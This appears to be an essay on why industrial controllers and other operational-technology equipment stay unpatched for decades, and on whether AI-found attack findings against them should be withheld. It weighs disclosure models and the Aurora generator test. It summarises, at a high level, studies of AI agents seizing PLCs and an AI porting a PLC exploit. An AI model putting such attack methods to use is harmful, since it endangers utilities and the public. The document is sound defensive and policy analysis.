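# Long-lived unpatched industrial equipment and the case for withholding AI attack findings

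## Why flaws in plant controllers stay open for decades

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers and networks that runs a physical process such as water treatment or power generation. Operational technology (OT) is a broader term that also covers building automation, rail signalling and electronic door locks. Much of this equipment works for decades with few software updates, and some of it has security flaws that its makers will never fix. In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Lee (September 2026) warned that AI-assisted analysis keeps turning up flaws in systems that nobody can easily patch.

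Anyone who tests an AI system against plant equipment has to decide how much of the result to publish. Some people think findings about equipment that can't be fixed are unusually dangerous to release. Others answer that secrecy delays fixes and leaves plant operators uninformed. Both positions depend on facts about the equipment, particularly why its flaws stay open for so long.

### The controller and the people around it

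Most of these disputes concern the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors. In a water tank, for instance, the PLC reads the level from a sensor, starts a pump if the level is below a target, and then reads the sensor again. *SoK* (López-Morales, Planta and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 17 years of research on PLC security, calls this loop the scan cycle. Each cycle takes milliseconds, and the pace should stay constant. If a cycle runs late, a timer puts the controller into a fault state, which is one good reason for engineers to be wary of adding anything to a PLC that works.

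Before PLCs, panels of relays controlled plants, and engineers had to alter the panel itself to change the process. The first PLC, the Modicon 084 of 1968, let them change the program instead. They still work in much the same way. An engineer writes the control program on a general-purpose computer, the engineering workstation, and uploads it to the PLC, usually over a network, so anyone who can send the PLC a new program can control the pump. Operators watch the process on a separate screen or panel, where they can also change targets such as the tank level.

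The big vendors include Siemens, Rockwell Automation (whose controllers carry the Allen-Bradley name), Schneider Electric, Mitsubishi Electric and Omron. The asset owner is the utility or company that operates the equipment, and owners vary widely in size. In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), NIST, the US standards institute, notes that thousands of public and private utilities and rural cooperatives supply American electricity. Between vendor and owner there is often an integrator, a firm that assembles the parts into a working system, and sometimes a maintenance contractor. So the people who write a patch usually work for a different organisation from those who have to install it, and the two may never have spoken.

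### Why owners leave patches uninstalled

Plant components can last 25 to 35 years, according to *Rethinking Vulnerability Disclosures In Industrial Control Systems* (Antova, 2017). This estimate comes from a practitioner who co-founded the security company Claroty and had earlier run industrial security services at Siemens, but measurements fit it. *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020) followed more than 10,000 internet-connected control devices for about four years and found that owners replaced 1.3% of the Siemens controllers and 5.0% of the Allen-Bradley ones. The method probably missed some replacements, but even if the true rate were several times higher, replacing all the controllers would take decades.

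Over such a life a controller needs many updates. SCADAfence's *Guide to Patching OT Devices* (2020) counts 13 in seven years for the Siemens S7-1500, a widely used modern PLC, or one every six or seven months for each device. Updating a PLC's firmware, its built-in software, often means taking both the controller and the process it runs offline. NIST says owners must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead and test changes exhaustively beforehand. SANS, a security training organisation, calls planned maintenance windows the safest time to patch, so a patch that arrives just after one window waits for the next.

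Engineers also fear, with reason, breaking something that works. SCADAfence describes a user whose S7-1500 upgrade failed and who ruined the controller while trying to return to the older version. This is one anecdote from a company that sells plant security, so it proves little about how often this happens. Vendors also often release incomplete patches, according to *Concluding OT:ICEFALL* (Wetzels and Hassanien, 2023), a report for the security company Forescout, and some of these patches led researchers to new flaws. An owner who has shut down a plant to install a patch, and then learns that another is needed, will be slower to install it.

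Safety rules add to the delay. Lee notes that an OT system is often certified with only a defined set of software, which the owner cannot easily change. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. *Legacy Systems, Real-World Impacts*, a security researcher's column in SecurityWeek, adds that the faulty code may be on a circuit board hundreds of miles away in an oil field, or that strict regulations may limit unscheduled updates.

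Plant owners may also lack anyone who knows enough to make the change. An update may have to pass through an integrator, and a contractor may have to install it. Dodson and colleagues suggest that a PLC maintenance contract may cover a single device or process, so that no contractor is responsible for testing the rest of the plant afterwards. Antova describes a similar gap within the owner's staff, where the engineers who run the equipment do not understand the security problem deeply enough and the security team cannot impose a policy that might stop production. Many owners do not have an exact list of what is on their networks. After 30 years, the person who first programmed the controller may well have retired.

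Many control devices report their firmware version to anyone who queries them over the network, so researchers can use scans to track updates from outside. Between 2015 and 2020, Dodson and colleagues saw at least one firmware update on only 0.5% of the Siemens controllers they could track and 1.8% of the Allen-Bradley ones. For building controllers made by Tridium, the figure was 22% to 30%, depending on the scanning service. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the building controller's position at the centre of its system, often under a contract covering the whole system, which lets one firm both install the update and test its effects.

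These figures are limited because only about 30% of the Siemens devices reported the serial number needed for tracking. They could also overstate neglect, since an owner who leaves a controller open to the internet may be more careless than most. Dodson and colleagues still expect a similar pattern on closed networks, where integrators, contractors and testing also slow patching.

An older study looks more favourable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, examined more than 100,000 exposed devices and found that fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. But that figure is an upper limit, and it covers a broad mix of devices. Building controllers and PLCs differ so widely that the overall rate could be far from the rate for either.

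The problem appears to have persisted. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, found 68,243 exposed OT devices, though an uncertain number were decoys set up to study attackers. Some of the real devices ran outdated firmware with critical flaws, still unpatched years after disclosure. The researchers could only conjecture about the reasons, but they too suggested downtime and fear of interrupting operations.

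### Three meanings of "unpatched"

So far, this section has covered patches that exist but that owners have not installed. People also use "unpatched" for flaws that no patch will ever fix, and for equipment that is insecure by design, meaning that it obeys any command it receives because its normal functions require no proof of identity. These differences matter for disclosure because an owner who learns of an available patch can install it at the next outage, while one who learns of a permanent flaw has no such definite step to take. If the equipment is insecure by design, an attacker may not need the disclosed information at all.

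A forever-day flaw is a publicly known flaw that has no patch and will never get one. The name plays on "zero day", a flaw that attackers can use before the vendor has had any time to fix it. The term reached a wider public through an Ars Technica article of 9 April 2012, summarised in Sonatype's *Rise of 'Forever Day' Bugs in Industrial Systems Threatens Critical Infrastructure* (2012). The article credited security researchers with coining the term and gave robotics software from ABB as the latest example. Eight days later, Schneier spread the term further in *Forever-Day Bugs* (2012), noting that in some cases the vendor acknowledged the bug but only added advice to the user manual on working around the threat.

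The article also quoted Terry McCorkle, an independent researcher of industrial equipment, whose remarks appear in Sonatype's *Most application vulnerabilities are "forever day" vulnerabilities* (2012). "They're just not going to get patched," McCorkle said. He then asked how many of the vendors' customers were set up to act on an advisory (a public notice describing a flaw and its remedy), which is still a fair question fourteen years later.

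A flaw in the S7-1500 shows how a modern product can end up with a defect that can't be patched. When a controller starts, it should check that its firmware is genuine, and that check has to rely on a part of the hardware that nobody can alter. In many S7-1500 models it did not. *Critical Architectural Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series*, by Red Balloon Security, which found the flaw, lists more than 100 affected models and explains that no firmware update can fix it because the defect is in the hardware. Siemens published its advisory in January 2023, stating "Currently no fix is planned" for affected products. It has since released new hardware versions with a secure start-up mechanism, and was still adding models to the list in January 2025. Owners of older units have to replace them or keep using them with the flaw.

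A permanent flaw is not necessarily a severe one. Siemens rated this one 4.6 out of 10 because exploiting it requires physical tampering. Red Balloon Security considered the danger somewhat broader, since an attacker might combine this flaw with another that works over a network. Even so, it is a much smaller worry for most plants than a permanent flaw that anyone can reach remotely, such as the Rockwell key flaw published in 2021 and exploited by 2026.

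Insecurity by design has an older cause. Many industrial protocols, the rules by which devices exchange messages, date from a time when controllers communicated over dedicated cables and anyone on the cable was presumably meant to be there. Vendors later moved these protocols to ordinary networks, often without adding authentication or encryption. As Dodson and colleagues explain, an intruder who can reach such a device can take control of it by sending correctly formed messages with the same commands an engineer would use. The GE D20 controller, one of the targets of Project Basecamp, which deliberately published attacks, dates from that earlier period.

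Forescout's OT:ICEFALL project aimed to show how common the condition still was. Its researchers published the main results in 2022 and closed the project in June 2023, having found 61 flaws in more than 100 products from 13 vendors. Some products had no effective authentication. In others, the operator's software checked the password, but the service behind it accepted commands without one. Wetzels and Hassanien also found broken security functions in products with security certification, and they worried that a certificate would lead owners to relax their other protections.

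Not all 61 flaws in the study are forever-day flaws. One affected Schneider Electric power meters, which sent the user's name and password in readable form with every message. Forescout withheld that flaw until the final report at the vendor's request, and by then Schneider Electric had built an encrypted channel for the protocol, which Forescout says dates back 30 years. So vendors can redesign old protocols when they choose to. But the encrypted channel is off by default, and Forescout says that some older product lines keep their weaknesses because they must remain compatible with earlier designs. If a vendor suddenly required every connected device to prove its identity, it could stop its customers' plants.

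### What the advisories offer

EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued 508 industrial advisories in 2025, 20% more than the year before. Dragos (2026), an industrial security company, found that 26% of advisories in the same year contained no patch or mitigation from the vendor. Its blog post on the same annual review, *Launched* (2026), puts the share at 25% and adds that Dragos had to supply alternative mitigations for 52%. In 2017, Antova cited a FireEye figure that 33% of flaws had no patch on the day of disclosure. The lower Dragos figures do not show an improvement, because they exclude advisories that offered a workaround but no patch.

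Most of these flaws apparently aren't urgent, which makes an advisory with no remedy less alarming. Dragos judged that only 2% or 3% of the flaws called for immediate action, that owners could handle 71% with other protections or at the next maintenance stop, and that they could leave 27% alone. EmberOT counted 2,203 industrial flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, and found confirmation that attackers had weaponised only 29 of them. Counting undetected attacks would raise that number, but is unlikely to bring it anywhere near 2,203.

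SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, an article on the Dragos review, gives a median of 24 days in 2025 between the disclosure of a flaw and a public exploit. An owner who must test the patch and book an outage weeks ahead can take longer than that to install it without being negligent.

Advice on alternatives to patching is scarce even for flaws that attackers are known to use. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, reviewed nearly 1,400 entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Only 13.4% came with a specific, usable alternative to the patch. For 70.4% the vendor's advisory had no alternative, and 11.3% had no advisory. Only two entries were classed as industrial control software. The rest concerned products such as Windows, browsers and firewalls, and the researchers estimated that about 65% of all entries involved products that could plausibly be found in a plant.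 The study therefore describes the computers around the controllers, through which attackers often get in, much better than the controllers themselves.

### Protection without a patch

An owner who cannot patch can still use compensating controls, which leave the flaw in place but make it harder to reach or use. The most common is separating networks. A PLC normally communicates with only a handful of other machines, and Lee recommends putting it on a small private network limited to those machines. This works against both forever-day flaws and insecurity by design, since a controller that carries out every command is much safer when few computers can send it commands.

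Lee's other main suggestion is "virtual patching", in which the owner installs a firewall in front of the controller to inspect incoming traffic and block known exploits. The flaw remains in the device, and the method works only if the attack looks different from normal traffic. An order to stop a pump looks the same whether an engineer or an intruder sends it, so for equipment that is insecure by design the firewall has to filter commands by sender. For the S7-1500 hardware flaw, Siemens advises owners to restrict physical access, for instance by keeping the controllers in locked cabinets.

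All of these measures can fail. Rodda and Mavroudis compare the approach to a walled garden, in which one breach of the perimeter exposes defenceless devices. Complete disconnection from other networks is rarer than owners believe because, as Lee observes, staff and contractors set up temporary links that become semi-permanent. Dragos found poor separation between office and plant networks in 81% of its assessments. Its clients are not a random sample, but they had at least sought help. On cost, Dodson and colleagues point out that a basic security appliance can cost as much as the controller it protects, and that the owner generally needs two, one for each end of the link. A small utility that has never seen an attack may rationally decline to buy them.

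Forescout warns against relying on compensating controls alone, because the chance of an attack can change quickly. It cites a flaw first reported, without details, in July 2015. A presentation gave the details in May 2016, and that December attackers used the flaw in Industroyer, malware aimed at electricity distribution. By March 2018 Metasploit, a widely available attack toolkit, included a ready-made exploit, which gave owners who had judged the risk low in 2015 another reason to reassess it.

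An owner needs to know how an attack reaches a device to choose a good compensating control, but vendors' advisories tend to omit such details. Huff and colleagues tried to fill the gap using public descriptions of flaws and exploits. They worked out 252 protective measures for 198 flaws, and network separation was the most frequent. Their ratings of how well each measure would work are expert judgements, not test results. A policy of withholding would keep some of the public information they used from defenders as well as attackers.

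## The argument for withholding and the argument against it

Withholding attack details from defenders might still be worthwhile if attackers lost more by it. Suppose an AI system, during a test, finds a way to attack a PLC. The argument for keeping the finding private has five premises:

1. The flaw will stay usable for years, because owners seldom patch or replace the equipment.
2. Publication will help attackers more than it helps owners, who have no patch to install.
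3. The harm is physical, and may include injuries or wrecked machinery.
4. Attackers would not soon learn of the flaw anyway.
5. Anyone can rerun an AI method cheaply against many products, so publishing one success endangers more than one product.

Only the last concerns AI. The others apply equally to a flaw that a person found by hand.

### Support for the premises

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) shows most clearly why missing patches matter. It was written after OpenAI delayed the release of its larger GPT-2 language models in February 2019, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, saying that malicious people would build such models anyway, that defenders needed to study the danger, and that obscurity was no protection. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether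 arguments that work for software flaws also work elsewhere.

In their account, publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws in physical locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. In this respect, a PLC with a permanent flaw is more like a lock than a web browser, even though it runs software.

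The risk of physical harm strengthens the case for withholding less than one might expect. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that greater potential harm amplifies the effect of disclosure, whether that effect is protective or harmful. If publication would protect a water plant, the danger to the town is a reason to publish. Control of a PLC also doesn't guarantee damage. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents network access to real PLCs running simulated processes. Fewer than a third of the attempts held the process in the chosen harmful state for 30 seconds.

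The premise that attackers would not soon learn of the flaw could be wrong if they discover it themselves or hear of it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession, meaning that attackers get the knowledge even if nobody publishes it. Publication therefore matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. A state agency with its own PLC laboratory may gain little from a published flaw, and a vandal with no training may not be able to use a bare description. Ready-made exploit code widens the zone because people with less skill, including the vandal, can use it.

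Researchers sometimes justify publishing a finding by saying that another team will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore this excuse and ask which decision they would want their whole field to make. That seems right, since otherwise every team could use the same excuse.

Developing an exploit costs roughly the same whether a product has a hundred users or a million, so attackers have concentrated on widely used products. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents reduce this fixed cost, which makes little-used and barely maintained systems, including embedded ones, worth attacking. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Forescout researchers used Claude to adapt an exploit from one WAGO controller to another in hours and for hundreds of dollars,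 although the process also left the device unusable.

Coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after a delay, also works poorly for AI attack methods. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) observe that the maker of a tool for one flaw can warn the vendor and wait for a patch. They call responsible disclosure "practically infeasible" for agents told to break into whatever they find, because there is no single vendor to warn. They also argue, by analogy with dangerous research in the life sciences, that nobody should openly publish a research model able to sabotage critical infrastructure by itself.

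Testers do withhold material, but not necessarily for the reasons above. Zhou and colleagues plan to leave runnable attack scripts, exact successful command sequences and complete records of successful attacks out of their public release because, they say, other people could replay this material directly. They do not mention the long life of the equipment. The argument from long-lived equipment combines Lee's warning about unpatchable systems with what Shevlane and Dafoe say about costly remedies and what Happe and colleagues say about general-purpose agents. None of these writers proposes the whole argument as a policy.

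### The replies

The oldest objection to withholding is that secrecy removes pressure on vendors. Happe and colleagues trace this dispute back decades, to practitioners who published flaws to force a response and vendors who preferred private coordination. The case for withholding rests on owners having no patch to install, but the lack of a patch is often a vendor's choice. Schneider Electric, for instance, eventually added encryption to its old protocol. Pressure can do much less about a hardware defect like the one in the S7-1500, because the vendor can improve only the units it has yet to build. The evidence on whether disclosure speeds up fixes is mixed.

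Compensating controls can protect a controller that no patch will ever fix, but owners can add them only if somebody tells them the controller needs protection. This counts against the claim that publication helps attackers more than owners. Plant owners also have a harder time than most companies finding the problem themselves. Happe and colleagues note that running an ordinary network scanner in a power plant could have catastrophic results because the equipment is so delicate.

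*RISK* (2026) describes an audit of a fertiliser plant whose owner put such information to use. The audit searched for attacks that use up the plant's margin for recovery before any alarm goes off, so that operators detect the attack too late to save the process. The researchers worked offline from the plant's records, with its operators and engineers taking part, and the plant changed its recovery guidance as a result. They told the plant directly and disguised sensitive details in the paper, so the case supports telling owners much more than it supports telling everyone.

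Findings shared only through private channels may never reach the owner. Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, wrote that locksmiths and criminals had known Blaze's master-key technique for over a century, but nobody had discussed it in public, so secrecy had mainly kept it from the people who bought the locks.

That history also supports another reply, that attackers rediscover flaws. How often they do so is uncertain, but PLCs may be less obscure than they look. Lee points out that even systems thought to run on a bespoke platform almost certainly contain common software libraries, so somebody studying an unrelated product could find the same flaw. AI makes rediscovery even more likely. If one team can search many products with little effort, so can others, and the withheld flaw may be among the first they find. The easier the search is to repeat, the weaker the assumption that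 attackers would not soon learn of the flaw, unless few people can use the method, for example because it depends on a model with limited access.

Withholding a test result does little against attackers who already have a way in. Some need no flaw, because the controller is insecure by design. Zhou and colleagues used only documented interfaces and claimed no new flaw, so they had nothing specific for a vendor to patch. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026).

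Even a finding that nobody rediscovers may leak, and leaks, like rediscovery, undermine the premise that attackers will not soon learn of the flaw. Schneier, advising virologists on whether to publish dangerous research, warned that "security based on secrecy is inherently fragile". Long equipment life makes leaks harder to prevent, because staff at the vendor, the integrator and the testing laboratory would have to keep quiet for decades, through job changes and company sales. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, adds that an adversary can learn from a clumsy attempt at suppression that an idea is valuable. The memoir *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller when the British government tried to ban it in the 1980s.

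Governments and buyers need the facts too. A regulator has to decide whether utilities should separate their networks, and a company choosing a PLC will want to know about a permanent defect before buying equipment that may run for 30 years. On this reply, the comparison between attackers and owners leaves out everyone else who could reduce the risk. In most cases, though, these parties need to know only that the problem exists and how severe it is, since a regulator can order utilities to separate their networks without having seen an exploit.

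### When disclosure helps defenders

Computer specialists say "there is no security through obscurity", but according to a wartime slogan, "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to work out when each is correct by asking how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Openness is best when disclosure helps defenders a great deal and attackers very little, as advocates of open-source software maintain. Military secrecy makes sense when disclosure helps attackers much more than defenders. Swire calls the case where both sides gain a lot "information sharing" and the case where neither does "the public domain".

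Those who argue for withholding treat an unpatchable controller as a military case. If the replies about shielding hold, it is instead a case of information sharing, and who receives the findings matters at least as much as whether they are disclosed.

Swire explains that secrecy so often fails on computers because a hidden defence works best against a first attack, and works badly if attackers can easily probe it many times and learn from each failure, as they can with mass-market software. PLCs are also mass-produced, so an attacker can buy one and experiment on it without any plant noticing. The layout of a particular plant is much closer to the military case, because an intruder may get only one or two attempts before someone reacts. By this reasoning, the *RISK* researchers were right to disguise the fertiliser plant's details, but the same secrecy would be less effective for a flaw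 in a controller that thousands of plants use.

The structure of the industry also favours disclosure by Swire's criteria. Disclosure helps defenders more when there are many third-party users, no reliable way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody who can order them all to act. An army can send a confidential instruction to every base, but a PLC vendor that sold through integrators 20 years ago may not know who owns its controllers, let alone be able to make those owners change anything.

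Firms that already serve plants could fill part of this gap. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports on a programme that brings Claude to OT defenders through 11 firms. Such programmes give defenders AI tools without publishing attacks, though an owner who doesn't work with any of the firms may get nothing from them.

Swire's model prompted an argument about how much attackers must already know for disclosure to be harmless. Swire compared the open-source position to the strongest form of the efficient-markets hypothesis, in which prices already reflect all public and private information. The Shostack + Friends Blog objected that attackers need only sufficient information, which can move through public, restricted and underground markets. This standard suits PLCs better, because an attacker who can already stop a pump with an ordinary command gains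 little from learning about another flaw in the same controller, but could gain a great deal from learning about a subtle flaw in a well-protected one.

### Scores, flaw reports and working attacks

"AI test results" include at least three kinds of information, and the argument for withholding applies very differently to each. A test score measures how far an AI system got in an attack test, without showing how. A flaw report describes a particular weakness in a particular product. A working attack is exploit code, or the prompts, tools and transcripts someone could use to repeat the attack.

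Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard, which he defines as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as a weapon blueprint, can be dangerous, but so can a general idea, because showing that something is possible encourages others to try it. Singling out even well-known information can create an attention hazard, because it helps an adversary with many options see which are worth pursuing. Bostrom doesn't weigh these dangers against the benefits of openness, so a finding can be an information hazard and still be worth publishing.

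The premises about equipment life, missing patches and rediscovery don't apply to a test score, because it contains no flaw that could stay usable for years. A score could still give people the idea of such attacks or direct their attention to particular targets. The general idea is not much of a secret now that attackers are using AI against Siemens controllers, but a detailed score can reveal more than an overall one. Zhou and colleagues report results separately for four controllers and name the protocols involved, some of which point to particular vendors, so a reader can see where the agents got in easily and where they mostly failed. Publishing this detail creates a mild attention hazard, but regulators and buyers need to know how capable AI systems have become.

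The argument for withholding is strongest for flaw reports. The equipment may keep the flaw for decades, its owner may have no patch, and an attacker may not have known where to look. The premise about cheap reruns matters less here, because the report concerns one weakness. The report still gives an attacker's own AI system a good place to start, and the SecureWorld figure suggests that a working attack often follows within weeks. But owners also need the report to choose a compensating control. Withholding it makes little sense when the equipment is insecure by design, since the "flaw" may be a function described in the manual.

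All five premises apply to a working attack, and publishing one helps equipment owners less than publishing other kinds of findings. An owner who knows that a controller accepts unauthenticated commands over a certain connection can restrict that connection without exploit code. The code helps a security firm check that a firewall rule works, and it can persuade a vendor who denies the problem, but a researcher can usually share it with them privately.

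An attack may also become more dangerous after publication if it is an AI agent rather than a script for one product. Happe and colleagues observe that users can replace the model inside such an agent with a better one, which gives the agent abilities that its makers never tested and may not have foreseen.

Zhou and colleagues' release plan addresses only part of this danger. They withhold the successful commands but plan to publish the benchmark framework, the process models, and cleaned-up prompts and tool descriptions. This prevents someone from copying a finished attack, but it does less to prevent someone with a similar PLC and a capable model from generating a new one, which is the concern behind the premise of cheap reruns. They acknowledge that the published material could reduce an attacker's effort, but judge the benefit to defenders and other researchers worth it. That decision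 is defensible, but anyone who fully accepts the premise would have to withhold more.

### A model of the choice

Deciding whether to withhold a flaw report is hardest when the equipment has no patch. The arithmetic below shows what the decision depends on, using this reference's own model and illustrative numbers.

Suppose owners remove or shield a share m of the vulnerable devices each year if nobody publishes the flaw, and a share M if somebody does. Suppose also that attackers rediscover an unpublished flaw at a rate of r a year, and that once they know it, they use it at the same rate however they learned of it.

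Under secrecy, the share of devices still vulnerable after t years is e^(−mt), and the chance that attackers know the flaw by then is 1 − e^(−rt). Integrating their product over all future years gives r/(m(m + r)), the average number of years a device is vulnerable while attackers know the flaw. Under publication, attackers know the flaw from the first day and vulnerable devices disappear at rate M, so the average is 1/M. Publication therefore does less harm when M is greater than m(1 + m/r).

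| Removed or shielded each year under secrecy (m) | Rediscovery rate (r) | M above which publication does less harm | That M as a multiple of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |

Antova's estimate of component life implies a rate of 3% or 4% a year. The value of 0.05 is a little higher, which leaves some room for shielding. Dodson and colleagues measured a slower replacement rate, closer to 0.01.

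If owners can do nothing with the information, M equals m and secrecy always leads to less exposure. If m is 0.05, publication means 20 years of exposure per device, compared with 13.3 under secrecy when r is 0.1 and 3.3 when r is 0.01. This is the strongest argument for withholding, and its assumption may hold at many plants. Geller (2026) reports in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* that disclosures and hacking campaigns have barely reduced the amount of important infrastructure left online. Owners who keep controllers online despite these disclosures and attacks may not respond to one more flaw report.

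But slow replacement also works against secrecy, because the secret has to hold for decades. With m at 0.05, half the devices are still vulnerable after about 14 years. The chance that the secret has survived that long is 87% if r is 0.01, but only 25% if r is 0.1. As the lower rows of the table show, when owners remove just 1% of devices a year and r is 0.1, publication does less harm than secrecy if it prompts them to deal with one more device in every thousand each year. Long equipment life makes a flaw more dangerous under either policy, but it reduces the proportional improvement that publication has to achieve.

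Several of the model's simplifications favour publication. It does not discount later harm, although a delay is valuable if it gives owners time to prepare or vendors time to build something better. With a discount rate of 3% a year and m still at 0.05, the thresholds rise from 0.075 to about 0.11 and from 0.30 to 0.69. The model also assumes that publication attracts no additional attackers, though Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone would suggest otherwise. If publication tripled the rate of use, the thresholds would also triple.

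The model's most consequential simplification is its assumption that owners under secrecy learn nothing when attacks begin. If the first attack alerted everyone, and owners then acted as fast as they would have after publication, secrecy would always come out ahead in this model, because some devices would already be gone by then. Aitel (2004), the founder of a security company, disputed Swire's comparison of computer and physical security on related grounds, arguing that people notice a stolen chair but may not know they have been hacked. A PLC attack that looks like an equipment fault could go on for years without warning anyone else.

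The model's other simplifications could favour either side. Real devices don't disappear at a constant rate, and owners may act quickly after a publication and then lose interest. Progress in AI will probably raise r over time, which weakens the case for secrecy. The model also treats every device as equally important, but a few large plants could account for most of the possible harm.

It also leaves out the option of telling only the owners. If a private warning makes them act at rate M while attackers still have to rediscover the flaw, the exposure is r/(M(M + r)). With m at 0.05, M at 0.1 and r at 0.01, that is about 0.9 years per device, compared with 3.3 under complete secrecy and 10 under publication. But thousands of owners would have to keep the warning secret. If it leaked often enough to raise r to 0.1, the exposure would be 5 years, longer than the 3.3 years if nobody were told.

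## Two findings that changed little while few owners knew of them

In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by switching its connection to the power grid on and off at the wrong moments. The US Department of Homeland Security, which had commissioned the test, briefed utilities in private and kept the technical details from the public. By 2014, few utilities seem to have installed the hardware that guards against the attack.

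The radio link that commands the brakes at the rear of US freight trains has a similar history, although its flaw became known sooner. The rail industry heard of the flaw in 2005 and again in 2012, and replacement of the equipment was due to begin only in 2026. In both cases, doubt about the risk, the trouble of fixing the flaw and the lack of a legal duty seem to have contributed more to owners' inaction than secrecy did, but secrecy probably did some harm in the generator case.

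### What the Aurora test showed

A generator that feeds the grid has to turn in step with it, so that their voltages rise and fall together. When the circuit breaker connecting them opens, the generator drifts out of step. If the breaker then closes at the wrong moment, the grid jerks the heavy rotor back into step. At worst, when the voltages are half a cycle apart, the voltage across the breaker is twice its normal value. According to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, the laboratory opened and reclosed the breaker out of step several times during the test, and the mechanical stress damaged the generator.

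Utilities had known for years that "bad things can happen" when a machine rejoins the grid out of step, according to *NERC Aurora Alert Update* (Francis, 2011), a transmission company's briefing for its customers. Power Magazine points out that an out-of-step reconnection can happen by accident as well as by attack. The test, which DHS called Aurora, added evidence that an intruder in the control system could cause one deliberately.

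Joe Weiss, a long-standing critic of the utilities, wrote in Control Global's *Latest Aurora information* that existing protective equipment did not cover very fast reconnections of this kind. The column is one of a series that supplies much of the public record on Aurora. No software patch can remove the weakness, because it comes from the way generators and grids behave. Owners need a compensating control, such as an extra protective device at the breaker or tighter limits on who can operate it.

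In September 2007, CNN broadcast a grainy video of the generator smoking and seizing up. ASIS International's *Slow Going in Utility Cybersecurity* (2009) says that somebody leaked the video, whereas EPRI says that DHS officials released it. The technical account remained restricted as "for official use only", a marking US agencies put on sensitive but unclassified material. Years later, Weiss wrote that most people still had only the CNN tape.

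### What the utilities heard and what they did

DHS briefed the utilities at an invitation-only meeting in March 2007, the month of the test, according to Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political*. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, then issued an advisory. Control Global's *ON the subject of Aurora…* dates an advisory to about June, so owners had a warning some three months before CNN showed the video.

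That advisory only made recommendations, and very few utilities acted on it, as Weiss complained in Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed*. More than three years after the test, NERC issued another notice, which SC Magazine's *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw* described as a requirement to implement protections. Francis described it more mildly to customers, as an alert with several options for reducing the risk, including better cybersecurity and limits on who could access the generator and breaker controls.

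Nobody seems to have published a count of the protective devices that utilities installed. Weiss wrote in *Aurora mitigation status and lack of industry credible response* (Control Global, August 2014) that the industry had done "very little other than paper studies". The Defense Department, which needs reliable power at its bases, was working with two utilities to demonstrate the devices. It ran them only in monitoring mode, so they could observe the grid but not disconnect anything. Some other utilities had begun their own tests. This suggests that only a handful of sites had the devices, but nearly all the evidence comes from Weiss, an impatient critic who wanted regulation. A more sympathetic observer might have found more.

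Weiss gave three reasons for the inaction. Many utilities thought the test was unrealistic. Many relied on a report by the utility Dominion Virginia and the consultancy Quanta, which predicted that the protective devices would cause spurious trips, disconnecting healthy equipment. Many also worried about NERC's original advisory, under which any device that Aurora could affect would become a "critical cyber asset", which brings regulatory duties.

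The worry about spurious trips deserves more weight than Weiss gave it. A generator that disconnects from the grid for no reason can contribute to a blackout, and utilities are held responsible for their blackouts. Nobody, however, had publicly reported an Aurora attack outside a laboratory. Weiss called the report's assumptions very questionable and said that laboratory tests had shown no undue risk to the grid. But the Defense Department kept its own devices in monitoring mode to avoid disturbing the grid, which suggests that the utilities' concern had not been settled.

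The rule on critical assets gave utilities a reason not to check whether they were exposed, because finding that they were would bring new obligations they could otherwise avoid. More publicity would not have removed that incentive.

Secrecy plausibly prolonged the dispute about whether the test was realistic. Weiss says industry experts installed the generator as it would have been in the field and validated the results, but an engineer who doubted this could not check it without access to the report. The warning may also have missed some of the people who needed it. NERC's infrastructure protection committee, which held a session on Aurora, was not made up of generation experts, and a major power-generation conference met 500 miles away on the same day. Factories with large motors face the same hazard, but an invitation-only meeting for utilities was unlikely to reach them. Sharing the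 test data with more engineers could have helped with these problems, but it would not have paid for the devices or required anyone to install them.

### The documents DHS released by mistake

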